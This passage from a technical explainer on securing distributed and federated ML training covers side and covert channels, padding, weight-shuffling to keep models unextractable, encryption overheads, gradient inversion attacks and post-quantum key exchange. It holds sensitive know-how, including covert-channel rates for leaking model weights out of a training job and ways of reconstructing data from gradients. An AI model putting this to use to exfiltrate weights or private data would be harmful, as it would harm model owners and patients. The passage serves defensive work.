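The NVLink attacks recognized programs from a fixed list and didn't recover any weights. They also used the P100 and V100, two old generations of GPU, and the same methods may not work on the switched NVLink networks in current servers. A more detailed leak is possible in principle. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes an attack from one GPU on another that recovered the number of neurons in a neural network.

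A program can also use timing to leak data deliberately. In *Bankrupt Covert Channel* (2020), two programs on different machines communicated over RDMA by slowing down requests to a third machine's memory. They reached 74 kilobits per second on a public research cloud. At that rate, a malicious program inside a training job would need 175 days to leak a 140 GB model, but only about a minute to leak a half-megabyte pair of adapter matrices.

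### Padding and constant-rate traffic

Padding hides a message's size by adding meaningless data. If a system rounds every message up to the next power of two, a 140 GB update grows by 83% to 256 GB. An observer then learns only that the original was between 128 and 256 GB. Padding a half-megabyte adapter to a full megabyte adds very little traffic.

Padding doesn't hide the timing of messages. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tested a classifier on encrypted requests from groups of AI agents to a language model. With all size information removed, the classifier still identified which of ten tasks the agents were working on 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Training traffic is more repetitive, so its timing may be at least as revealing.

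To hide the timing as well, machines would have to send data at a constant rate and fill the gaps with dummy traffic. *TopoOpt* found that communication took up to 60% of a training step at Meta. If a 10-second step has 6 seconds of communication followed by 4 of computation, keeping the links full throughout increases the traffic by two thirds. The operator could instead run the links constantly at 60% of their speed, but the communication would then take 10 seconds and the whole step 14, extending a 60-day run to 84 days.

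Even if machines send data at a constant rate, an observer could see which ones exchange traffic. A single ring of 64 machines has 64 links, and hiding the ring completely would mean sending dummy traffic between all 2,016 pairs. Inside a cluster, that is hard to justify just to conceal the model's size. Constant-rate sending makes more sense on a leased line between two data centres, where the company has already paid for the capacity and outsiders are more likely to be watching.

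### Models that no participant holds in full

Encryption can't hide the weights from the machines that train them. This is a serious problem for volunteer projects that want to sell access to the finished model and share the income, because any participant with a complete copy could sell access too. Long (2024) argued in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that such a project needs an unextractable model, one that no group of participants can copy using less computing power than it would take to train a new one.

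Pipeline parallelism gives each participant only a few layers, but an attacker can still collect the whole model by leaving and rejoining under new names until they have held every stage. Suppose a project keeps ten copies of each of seven stages and assigns machines to them at random, and the attacker controls one machine in a thousand. After 1,000 reassignments, the attacker has almost certainly seen all seven stages.

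In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) try to make the collected pieces useless by changing the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does. In a toy model, stage 1 multiplies its input by 6 and stage 2 multiplies the result by 5, so the model multiplies its input by 30. The participants pick a random number, say 2, multiply stage 1 by it and divide stage 2 by it. The stages become 12 and 2.5, and their product is still 30. Next time they pick 5, which gives 60 and 0.5. An attacker who combines stage 1 from before the second change with stage 2 from after it gets 12 × 0.5 = 6 instead of 30.

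Real stages need random invertible matrices instead of single numbers. One participant multiplies its last weight matrix by a matrix T, its neighbour multiplies its first weight matrix by the inverse of T, and both then delete T. The researchers estimate that this cuts the attacker's chance in the example above to about one in 46 million. In tests on GPT-2 models, changing the weights every 100 steps made training 1.6% slower and hardly affected the final error.

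An attacker could still stitch together mismatched stages and retrain the result. For a model with about a billion parameters, this took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch. That would deter most volunteers, but it does not meet Long's 2024 definition, and a wealthy competitor might still want to save up to 40% of the compute.

Long and colleagues ran all their experiments on single machines, assumed that most participants are honest, and left out timing attacks. The scheme still needs encrypted links, because neighbours send each other the random matrices, and an eavesdropper who recorded all of them could make old and new stages fit together again. The researchers also acknowledge that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them for safety problems or disable the model.

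## What each protection costs in time and bandwidth

PyTorch's developers leave encryption out for performance, and AWS warns that encryption can slow training. The slowdown depends on how fast the machines can encrypt and how much of each step they spend waiting for the network.

Suppose a training step has 7.5 seconds of computation followed by 2.5 seconds of communication, which is 25% of the step. If encryption halves the network's throughput, communication takes 5 seconds and the step takes 12.5, which is 25% longer. In general, the percentage slowdown is the share of the original step spent waiting for communication, multiplied by the percentage increase in communication time.

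Training software usually reduces the wait by sending the first gradients while it is still computing the rest. If up to 4 seconds of communication can overlap with computation, the unencrypted step takes 7.5 seconds. With encryption, communication takes 5 seconds, so 1 second doesn't overlap and the step takes 8.5 seconds, or 13% longer. If all 5 seconds overlapped, encryption wouldn't slow training.

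### Encryption in cards, processors and switches

The best result for encrypted RDMA comes from a network card that Heer and colleagues built. It filled a 100-gigabit link with encrypted transfers, and encryption added only about 25 nanoseconds of delay. But the card used ECB mode, which doesn't produce authentication tags. AES-GCM would need more circuitry to produce them. Based on early tests and earlier research, Heer and colleagues also report that the encryption circuits in NVIDIA's BlueField cards couldn't run at full network speed.

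For comparison, a 16-core AMD server processor encrypted the same kind of traffic at about 29 gigabits per second on very large transfers. At that speed, communication over a 100-gigabit link would take about 3.5 times as long. A training step in which communication took 25% of the time would take 62% longer if communication did not overlap with computation.

Newer processors encrypt much faster. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured AES-GCM at up to 13.9 GB (111 gigabits) per second on a single core of a recent Intel processor. Part of the gap is probably because the processor in the AMD test had to keep checking whether data had arrived. One modern core could encrypt data more than 20 times as fast as the 5-gigabit links in Google's four-region training run could carry it, so speed is a poor reason to leave long-distance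 links unencrypted.

Encrypting in a switch was far slower. Bångsbo and colleagues used two servers with 40-gigabit cards. Unencrypted RDMA reached 37.2 gigabits per second, while the encrypting switch reached at most 1.9, with 128 bytes of data per packet. At those speeds, sending each machine's 245 GB in the earlier eight-machine example would take 53 seconds unencrypted and 17 minutes encrypted. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tests used different traffic. But the switch also began losing many packets at 256 bytes of data each, whereas RDMA packets can carry 4,096.

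Gao and colleagues tested SMT with AES-GCM on 100-gigabit NVIDIA network cards, mostly against TLS. SMT handled up to 41% more small requests per second than TLS, but 3% to 15% fewer when messages were 8 kilobytes. Because TLS also encrypts, these figures don't measure how much encryption itself slows communication.

Moving SMT's encryption from the processor to the network card raised throughput by 5% to 11% for 1-kilobyte messages. For 500-kilobyte messages, it improved response time by only about 1%, because copying the data took longer than encrypting it. RDMA avoids most of that copying, so slow encryption would probably be more noticeable in RDMA transfers.

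Setting up a connection takes almost no computing time by comparison. The steps that Gao and colleagues timed add up to about 1.6 milliseconds of computing for both machines together, and a training connection can stay open for days.

### Data-parallel training in GPU enclaves

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* reports much larger slowdowns. In 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California trained six models with ordinary data parallelism, ranging from the image classifier ResNet-50 to the language model GPT2-XL. NVIDIA hadn't released a suitable driver for encrypted traffic between GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs. On a single H100, training times with this code were within 16% of those in the real confidential mode for the image models and within about 1% for the language models, but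 the researchers couldn't make the same comparison on a multi-GPU system.

The slowdowns below are relative to the same training without encryption.

| GPUs | Encryptions and decryptions per GPU in each all-reduce | Step time, ResNet-50 | Step time, worst model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 times | 16.8 times (GPT2-Large) |
| 4 | 12 | 3.3 times | 42.4 times (GPT2-Large) |
| 8 | 28 | Not given | 81.8 times (GPT2-XL) |

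Across all six models, the average was 8.7 times with four GPUs and 16 times with eight.

In each of the ring's 2(N − 1) transfers, every GPU encrypts one slice and decrypts another, so each GPU performs 4(N − 1) cryptographic operations per all-reduce. PyTorch divides the gradient into buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, so that communication can overlap with computation. ResNet-50 needed 5 all-reduces per step and GPT2-XL needed 142. With four GPUs, each GPU therefore performs 60 cryptographic operations per step for ResNet-50 and 1,704 for GPT2-XL.

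When a ring grows from two GPUs to eight, the number of operations rises sevenfold, but the data each GPU sends rises only from 1 to 1.75 times the size of the gradient. Most of the added time therefore seems to be a fixed overhead for each operation. Authentication contributes to this overhead because each stage of the tag calculation needs the result of the previous one, whereas AES can encrypt many blocks in parallel. The researchers split the tag calculation into chunks to speed it up.

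Increasing the bucket size, the amount of data sent in each all-reduce, from 44 MB to 430 MB cut the number of transfers for GPT2-XL from 145 to 9. Each transfer had 1.6 times as much encryption overhead, but total encryption overhead fell by 90%. Doubling the bucket size again gave a worse result because it saved only one more transfer.

With the best bucket size, training GPT2-XL on two GPUs took 1.62 times as long as without encryption, and reportedly 3.03 times as long on four. But the paper's four-GPU figures are inconsistent. It gives a slowdown of 41.6 times before the change and says the change made training 7.31 times faster, which would leave a slowdown of 5.7 times, not 3.03.

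GPT2-XL was also an unfavourable test because each GPU had memory for only one text per step, so it did little computation but still sent a full-sized gradient. A larger batch would reduce the relative slowdown by adding computation without enlarging the gradient. Sharded training of the same model on two GPUs took only 21% longer with encryption, probably because it used five large operations per step instead of 142 smaller ones.

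### Blackwell's hardware encryption

Hardware encryption greatly reduces these costs. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, trained models with and without confidential mode on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

| Model | Step without protection | Step in confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
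| 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

(A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts.)

In a separate test on four of the GPUs, encryption slowed an all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB per second. This is a 16% loss, not the 10% that Asad and Grunseid list, and it makes each all-reduce take 19% longer. If communication took 25% of a step and did not overlap with computation, the step would be about 5% longer. Very small transfers slowed more, with their delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

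The whole training slowdown has been attributed to encrypted communication between GPUs. Transfers took 19% longer and training steps took 13% longer, so communication would have to fill about 70% of each step to explain all of it. That is possible, because the 41-billion-parameter runs used tensor parallelism, which exchanges activations in every layer. But some of the slowdown may have had another cause, because in confidential mode each command from the main processor to a GPU took at least 12 microseconds longer.

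Asad and Grunseid didn't test data-parallel training, so their results don't directly replace the 2025 ones. But the all-reduce is the same basic operation, and a 19% penalty is much smaller than the slowdowns in the emulation. Customers with H100s can't get this smaller penalty because those GPUs don't encrypt NVLink. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that protected traffic between H100s has to go through the CPU.

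B200s have a similar problem when training spans several servers. Confidential mode blocks network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted path between a GPU and the CPU, and adding CPU threads didn't make it faster. A 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 GB per second. If this detour made communication five times slower, and communication didn't overlap with computation, a training step that had spent 25% of its time on communication would take twice as long.

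They didn't measure training across servers, so this is only an estimate. A new standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, but their system didn't yet support it.

### Extra bytes and rounds in secure aggregation

Masking adds very little time or bandwidth when there are few clients and the model is small. In *SecFD-FL* (2026), five clients train a model of 46,860 parameters to forecast demand for electric-car charging. A masked update is 183 kilobytes, the same as an unmasked one. The key exchange adds 640 bytes for the whole group, and generating the masks takes each client about 10 milliseconds per round, less than 0.1% of the training time. These figures don't include any secret shares for recovering from dropouts.

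Larger groups have to send more data, as in the 1.73-fold increase for 1,024 clients described earlier. But generating masks needn't take long, even for a 70-billion-parameter model. At 26 bits per value, one mask is about 228 GB. A client using AES at the single-core speed that Asad and Grunseid measured would need 16 seconds per neighbour to generate it. Sending the update would usually take longer.

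*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) applies extra masking to some entries of each update. With 256 clients and extra masks on 10% of entries, this took 1.6 seconds longer on the client side and 6 seconds longer on the server than the earlier Flamingo protocol.

One-message protocols such as OPA reduce waiting but need more computation. In *DisAgg*, clients instead send secret shares of their updates to a small committee of other clients, which adds up the shares. *DisAgg* reports a 4.6-fold speedup over OPA for 100,000 phones with 100,000 values each.

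Avoiding extra rounds can also mean sending far more data. In *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*, a client with 65,536 values uploads 6.3 MB, or about 96 bytes per value. The paper reports this as a 12-fold increase over 8-byte numbers, but it is a 48-fold increase over the 2-byte values common in large models. The upload size doesn't grow with the number of clients.

### The size of homomorphic ciphertexts

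Homomorphic encryption can expand updates even more. In *HE-OFT* (2026), which uses CKKS, a ciphertext holding 16,384 values takes up 4 mebibytes, or 256 bytes per value. An update for the 70-billion-parameter model would grow from 140 GB to about 18 TB, and uploading it over a 1-gigabit connection would take 40 hours instead of 19 minutes. The half-megabyte pair of adapter matrices would grow to 67 MB, which is manageable for a hospital. CKKS ciphertexts can be smaller if the server only has to add them.

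Encryption time also depends on how much a client encrypts. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) reports about 15 seconds per client to encrypt an adapter update and less than a second to decrypt the sum. For the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, *HE-OFT* cites 242 seconds and 386 MB per update with the SHE-LoRA method, even though SHE-LoRA encrypts only 0.125% of the parameters. If local training takes an hour per round, 242 seconds adds about 7%.

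### Encrypting only the most revealing entries

In SHE-LoRA, a selective encryption method, a client ranks the entries of its update by how much they might reveal, encrypts the top ones homomorphically and sends the rest unencrypted. *SHE-LoRA* (2025) reports that this cut traffic by 99.71% compared with encrypting a whole adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model.

Encrypting only part of an update saves much less bandwidth as the encrypted share grows. At 96 bytes per encrypted value and 2 per unencrypted one, encrypting 10% of an update makes it 5.7 times as large, and encrypting 40% makes it about 20 times as large. When clients choose different entries to encrypt, an earlier method, MaskCrypt, makes every client encrypt all of them. If ten clients each chose a separate 10%, each would have to encrypt its whole update.

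*Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, August 2025) tested four ways of choosing which gradient entries to encrypt. The first was sensitivity, meaning how much an entry changes when the input changes slightly. The others were the entry's size, the size of the corresponding weight, and the product of the two.

The researchers tried three passive attacks. Inverting Gradients searches for an image that produces the captured gradient, LAMP does the same for text, and DAGER uses the subspace test for tokens. The attacker had the model and the correct labels, and every gradient came from a single example. They used ten images for Inverting Gradients, five texts from each dataset for LAMP and ten for DAGER. They ran each attack at least five times per example and kept the best reconstruction.

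The table gives the smallest share that had to be encrypted to make the average reconstruction poor. For text, "poor" meant an average word-overlap score of 0.2 or less out of 1.

| Attack, model and data | Sensitivity | Gradient × weight | Gradient size | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients, LeNet, photographs | 30% | 20% | 20% | Failed |
| Inverting Gradients, larger image model, photographs | 30% | 30% | 20% | Failed |
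| LAMP, BERT, CoLA sentences | Failed | 60% | 40% | Failed |
| LAMP, GPT-2, CoLA sentences | Failed | 50% | 10% | Failed |
| LAMP, GPT-2, film reviews | 60% | 30% | 10% | Failed |
| DAGER, GPT-2, CoLA sentences | 0.5% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| DAGER, GPT-2, film reviews | 0.2% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

"Failed" means that no tested share was enough. Gradient size worked best overall, and clients can use it without extra calculations. Estimating sensitivity for GPT-2 took about 45 minutes, even with an approximation. Encrypting all of GPT-2's attention layers, about 23% of the entries, stopped DAGER, but LAMP still reached a word-overlap score of 0.71.

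Gu and colleagues gave the attacker favourable conditions, so clients with larger batches might need to encrypt less. But the low figures for DAGER are not very reassuring, because DAGER is easily disrupted and the tests came before the sturdier TIGER attack. The results also give no reason to think that 0.125% is enough against an attack like LAMP, although SHE-LoRA protects adapters rather than whole models.

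A more basic weakness of encrypting only the largest entries is that a gradient can contain the same information many times, so the unencrypted entries can still reveal the input. In the earlier single-layer example, suppose the input is (3, 1) and two outputs have error signals of 0.5 and 0.1. The first output's gradient entries are 1.5 and 0.5 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. The second output's are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Encrypting the largest half hides all of the first output's entries, but dividing the second output's weight gradients by its bias gradient still gives (3, 1).

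### Ordinary ciphers in place of homomorphic encryption

*Federated Learning is Better with Non-Homomorphic Encryption* (Burlachenko, Alrowithi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to avoid adding updates. In each round, the clients use a shared random seed to divide the model's parameters into separate blocks, one per client. With six parameters and three clients, client 1 might send the gradient entries for parameters 2 and 5, client 2 those for 1 and 6, and client 3 those for 3 and 4. Each client encrypts its block with AES, using a key that all the clients share. The server joins the encrypted blocks and sends them to all the clients without having to read them.

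Each entry of the combined gradient now comes from one client's data instead of an average. The blocks change at random every round, so the result is correct on average but noisier. In a regression test with 50 clients, training became unstable at half the step size that ordinary gradient descent used. Training may therefore need extra rounds, which would use up some of the bandwidth saved per round.

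For ResNet-18, an image model with 11.2 million parameters, each of ten clients uploaded 4.26 MB per round instead of the 42.65 MB required by unencrypted FedAvg. AES added 32 bytes per message. CKKS needed too much memory to run on this model at a comparable security level, and the researchers didn't report training times. In the smaller regression test, CKKS was about three times slower than a simpler AES scheme without blocks. However, the simpler scheme uses a lot of bandwidth because the server has to send all 50 updates to every client.

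The saving depends on clients trusting each other. If one client gives the server the shared key, the server can read every block. Even honest clients can decrypt part of each other's raw gradients, which secure aggregation would hide. With ten clients, they see a tenth of each gradient per round, and Chen and colleagues' attack on adapters still worked more than half the time with 90% of the entries missing. The method suits a case Burlachenko and colleagues suggest, in which one person owns all the devices and rents a server from another company. It is a poor substitute for homomorphic encryption among hospitals that don't want to show each other their data.

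### When speed still justifies plaintext

Cost is still a reasonable argument for leaving traffic unencrypted on an isolated, single-tenant cluster with fast links and network cards that can't encrypt at full speed. If encrypting in software made a 60-day run 25% longer, the operator would pay for another 15 days of computing for what may be a small gain in security.

The argument doesn't apply to federated clients or links between distant sites, where ordinary AES is usually faster than the connection. It is also weak for new clusters whose network cards run AES-GCM in hardware. Operators should test those cards by running a few hundred training steps with encryption on and off before deciding that it is too slow.

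None of these studies measured the case that matters most for large training runs, which is data-parallel or sharded training across many servers with current GPUs and AES-GCM encryption in the network cards. A useful test would change only the encryption and report both the step time and how long the GPUs waited for data. It would also repeat the runs with the GPUs in confidential mode, because sending data through the main processor could slow training far more than encrypting it in the network cards.

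## How long captured traffic stays secret

An eavesdropper who can't decrypt recorded traffic today can keep it until someone finds a way, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". Upgrading the encryption later won't protect traffic the eavesdropper has already recorded.

Recorded weights are easy to store, since the 140 GB that one federated client downloads would fit on a memory card. Gradients take up far more space because an eavesdropper who can't decrypt them yet has to keep them all. At 140 GB per step, the gradients from a 100,000-step run would fill about 470 drives of 30 TB each.

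### Why the key exchange is the weak point

The usual key exchange is a form of Diffie-Hellman, which relies on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. Suppose a hospital and a server agree publicly to use powers of 5 modulo 23. The hospital picks the secret 3 and sends 5³ modulo 23, which is 10. The server picks the secret 7 and sends 5⁷ modulo 23, which is 17. The hospital then computes 17³ modulo 23, the server computes 10⁷ modulo 23, and both get 14. An eavesdropper who sees the 10 has to work out which power of 5 produced it, which takes three tries with numbers this small.

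TLS usually runs a version of this on an elliptic curve, where the machines add points on a curve instead of multiplying numbers. The two most common choices, P-256 and X25519, use numbers of about 256 bits. The best published method for breaking them on an ordinary computer takes around 2¹²⁸ steps. A large enough quantum computer could break them quickly with Shor's algorithm, which also factors the large numbers behind RSA, an older public-key method.

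AES is much harder to attack. A quantum computer could in theory find a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps, but most of them would have to run one after another, so cryptographers generally still consider AES-128 safe. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an AI-found attack on AES-128 that was at least 200 times faster than earlier ones. It works on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ blocks chosen by the attacker, far more than the roughly 2⁵⁰ blocks in all the gradients of the 100,000-step run.

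An attacker who breaks the key exchange doesn't need to attack AES, because TLS derives the AES keys from the shared secret. Each new connection has its own key exchange, which limits the damage on the web, where connections are short. A training connection can stay open for days, and TLS derives its later keys from earlier ones, so an attacker who recorded the start of the connection could expose every update sent over it by breaking one exchange. Reconnecting regularly would force the attacker to break more exchanges, which helps if each one takes a lot of computation to break.

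Replacing digital signatures is less urgent for protecting recorded traffic, because forging a server's signature in 2031 wouldn't decrypt a session from 2026. It would, however, let the attacker impersonate the server from then on.

### Why delay helps weights more than patients

Weights lose much of their value as better models appear. A thief who decrypted a copy of GPT-4 now would get a model that several free ones outperform. Some risks last longer, because old weights may contain passages of private training data, and a model that can help with cyberattacks will still be able to do so in five years.

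Medical data can stay sensitive for a lifetime. A ten-year-old's diagnosis of an inherited disease may matter for 70 years, and to relatives as well. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but that most people don't have secrets that need such long protection. Hospital records are closer to the NSA's secrets than to Bellovin's example of ordinary data, a list of Amazon purchases.

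After decrypting an update, the attacker still has to reconstruct the records from the gradient. But gradient inversion will probably improve while the recording sits in storage. TIGER, for example, succeeded on 16-bit gradients that had defeated DAGER, an attack from two years earlier. If the attacker also recorded the model that the server sent to the hospital, decrypting that session would supply the weights these attacks need. If the client added properly calibrated noise before encrypting the update, the noise would still protect the records after decryption.

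### The lattice papers of 30 November

ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024, is the main replacement for elliptic-curve key exchange. Its security depends on how hard it is to solve linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small errors. For example, x + 2y = 8 and 3x + y = 9 give x = 2 and y = 3. If errors change the right-hand sides to 9 and 8, the solution becomes x = 1.4 and y = 3.8, which round to the wrong whole numbers. ML-KEM uses hundreds of unknowns. Cryptographers chose this lattice problem because they knew of no efficient way to solve it, even on a quantum computer.

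The middle size of ML-KEM has 768 unknowns, and an ordinary table of coefficients for them would have 589,824 entries. To speed up the arithmetic, ML-KEM builds the table from a 3 × 3 arrangement of 256 × 256 blocks. Only 256 numbers define each block, so 2,304 define the whole table. Cryptographers call this a structured lattice, with degree 256 and rank 3.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a set of AI-assisted papers on lattices. One gives a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several outside cryptographers, who published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as the Cryptography Incident Review Group. For a fixed rank, they give the running time as

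n^O(log n)

where n is the degree. Leaving out constants and the effect of the rank, doubling the degree from 256 to 512 would raise this cost from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. A cost of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

The omitted factors are enormous at practical sizes. The group estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, while the best earlier attacks need far fewer. The number of operations also rises steeply with the rank, and larger versions of ML-KEM have a higher rank but the same degree.

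Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a Reuters report that the result lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and in ML-DSA, a related signature standard. The review group expects the attack to improve soon, but it isn't clear that this will make ML-KEM easier to break. The group still advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits agrees that people already using ML-KEM don't need to do anything for now (Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

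### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December, the NSA urged operators and vendors of US national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. The NSA also said that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use.

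Some early coverage connected the NSA's push to the lattice papers, including *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), which reported that the push followed them. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the two are unrelated. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in existing cryptography while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods.

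| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30 November, with the full papers | 2 and 5 December, without technical details |
| What they affect | Structured lattices, including those in ML-KEM | Some cryptography now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Quantum computer needed | Yes, an impossibly large one | Not disclosed |
| Advice | Keep moving to ML-KEM | Move to ML-KEM faster |

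The NSA's advice suggests that the weakness is in public-key cryptography, because post-quantum standards replace public-key methods and leave AES in place. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) goes further and concludes that P-256 and X25519 are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but still accepted RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, and warns that recorded sessions may become readable much sooner than expected.

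Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. He reasonably points out that the NSA might have published the same list without any new attack, since its earlier guidance already called for P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. But the companies have since confirmed that they found real weaknesses, and the NSA relaxed its long-standing opposition to combining old and new key exchanges, which suggests it is in a hurry. Valsorda's guess is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't settle which algorithms are affected. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who was briefed on the discovery, told people to assume it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

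The companies and the US government say there is no immediate threat to the public, but Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many websites, has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027.

Quantum computers are a separate reason to hurry. In an earlier post, Cloudflare reported an estimate that breaking P-256 might need only about 10,000 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), and inferred from Google's plans that the company worries a capable machine could exist by 2030. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directs US agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030.

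### What recorded training traffic would reveal

The NSA and the AI companies wrote about cryptography in general, so we have to infer the consequences for training from how each protection works.

If someone breaks the key exchange in a recorded TLS session, they can read everything in it. IPsec normally starts with a Diffie-Hellman exchange too, so an attacker could recover weights from a recorded link between two data centres in the same way. MACsec can instead use secret keys that an operator loads at both ends. This leaves no public-key exchange to break, but anyone who later steals the key may be able to read old recordings.

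Anyone who taps an isolated network with unencrypted traffic can read the data immediately. But if isolation keeps eavesdroppers from recording any traffic, later advances in code-breaking can't expose it. Operators with valuable weights therefore have a reason to isolate a network even after encrypting its traffic.

In the 2017 secure aggregation protocol, clients derive their pairwise masks from Diffie-Hellman keys that the server relays. If a server kept the transcript and could recover one client's secret key from its public key, it could compute all of that client's pairwise masks. The client's private mask wouldn't protect an update it had delivered, because the other clients would already have released enough shares for the server to remove that mask.

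In the earlier example, client 1 sent 16 after adding masks of 30 and 81. Anyone who learns those masks can recover the client's number by computing 16 − 30 − 81 = −95, which is 5 modulo 100. The server needs to break only one key for each update it wants to read. An outside eavesdropper would normally have to break the TLS connections as well.

Upgrading TLS doesn't protect the masked updates from the server, which legitimately receives them. The clients also have to replace the key exchange that produces the masks. ML-KEM can't directly replace Diffie-Hellman, in which a client publishes one value that works with every partner. With ML-KEM, one member of each pair has to send the other a separate ciphertext. Each ciphertext is 1,088 bytes in ML-KEM-768, the middle parameter set, which adds up to about a megabyte per client in a group of 1,000. This is negligible next to a large update.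 The protocol's method for handling dropouts would also need changes.

The secrecy of CKKS, the homomorphic scheme for lists of real numbers, rests on structured lattices rather than Diffie-Hellman. Anthropic's quantum algorithm attacks lattices of this kind, and CKKS may be more exposed than ML-KEM. The review group notes that the attack's advantage grows with the degree, and CKKS normally has the lowest possible rank. A CKKS ciphertext usually holds half as many values as its degree, so the 16,384-value ciphertexts in *HE-OFT* imply a degree of 32,768, compared with 256 in ML-KEM.

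This does not show that CKKS is broken. The group's resource estimate covers the NIST standards, not CKKS, and the attack still needs a quantum computer. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, writes that threatening today's deployed systems would take astronomical resources. Goldwasser won the Turing Award but also co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption. Hospitals that expect decades of secrecy from CKKS should want a separate estimate for its larger parameters. The server, unlike an eavesdropper, doesn't need to intercept the ciphertexts, because clients send them to it.

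Attested hardware also depends on public-key cryptography. When a key broker releases a checkpoint key, it encrypts that key for one virtual machine. If the encryption uses RSA or an elliptic curve, a cloud provider that records the message and keeps a copy of the encrypted checkpoint might later recover the weights. Someone who could forge new attestation reports might also get a broker to release more keys, though forging old reports wouldn't expose past traffic.

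### Hybrid key exchange

A hybrid key exchange runs a classical method and ML-KEM together. In the most widely available version, X25519MLKEM768, the client sends an X25519 public value and an ML-KEM public key. The server sends back its own X25519 value and a secret encrypted with the ML-KEM key. Both sides then have two shared secrets, which they join and feed into the usual key-derivation function. An eavesdropper has to recover both secrets to get the AES keys.

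This adds about 2.3 kilobytes to the start of a connection, which is negligible compared with a 140 GB update. AES still encrypts the update, so the network cards' encryption circuits don't need replacing and long transfers run at the same speed.

A hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM protects a session as long as either method remains unbroken. But if Valsorda is right about X25519, the hybrid already depends mostly on ML-KEM. It is still a reasonable choice, since the published attack on ML-KEM is far from practical. The review group recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations and using the highest security level that an application can support.

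### Support in training software and cloud links

Ryan reports that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM in TLS, and that OpenSSH, a common tool for logging in to remote machines and copying files, also supports ML-KEM. By spring 2026, more than 65% of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, according to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*. That figure mostly reflects people's browsers and doesn't show how many training machines use post-quantum encryption.

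For federated learning, support for the hybrid key exchange depends on the TLS library at each end. OpenSSL, which many Linux programs use, has included it since version 3.5, released in April 2025. Flower and FLARE normally connect through gRPC, which may come with its own TLS library, so updating the operating system might not add support. TLS lets the two sides settle on any method they both support, so a hospital with old software could get a classical key exchange without warning, even if the server offers the hybrid. The operator should check which method each connection uses and, once every client supports the hybrid, refuse the others.

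PyTorch sends its distributed traffic unencrypted, so it has no key exchange to upgrade. Operators can protect that traffic between sites by sending it through an encrypted tunnel, such as Cloudflare's IPsec service, which now offers hybrid ML-KEM. Inside a cluster, the network cards can keep encrypting with AES, but the software that supplies their keys needs a post-quantum key exchange.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined other companies in early December in urging organizations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. But a cloud provider that supports ML-KEM on its websites may not use it on the links between data centres or GPUs, so customers need to ask about the particular link that carries their gradients.

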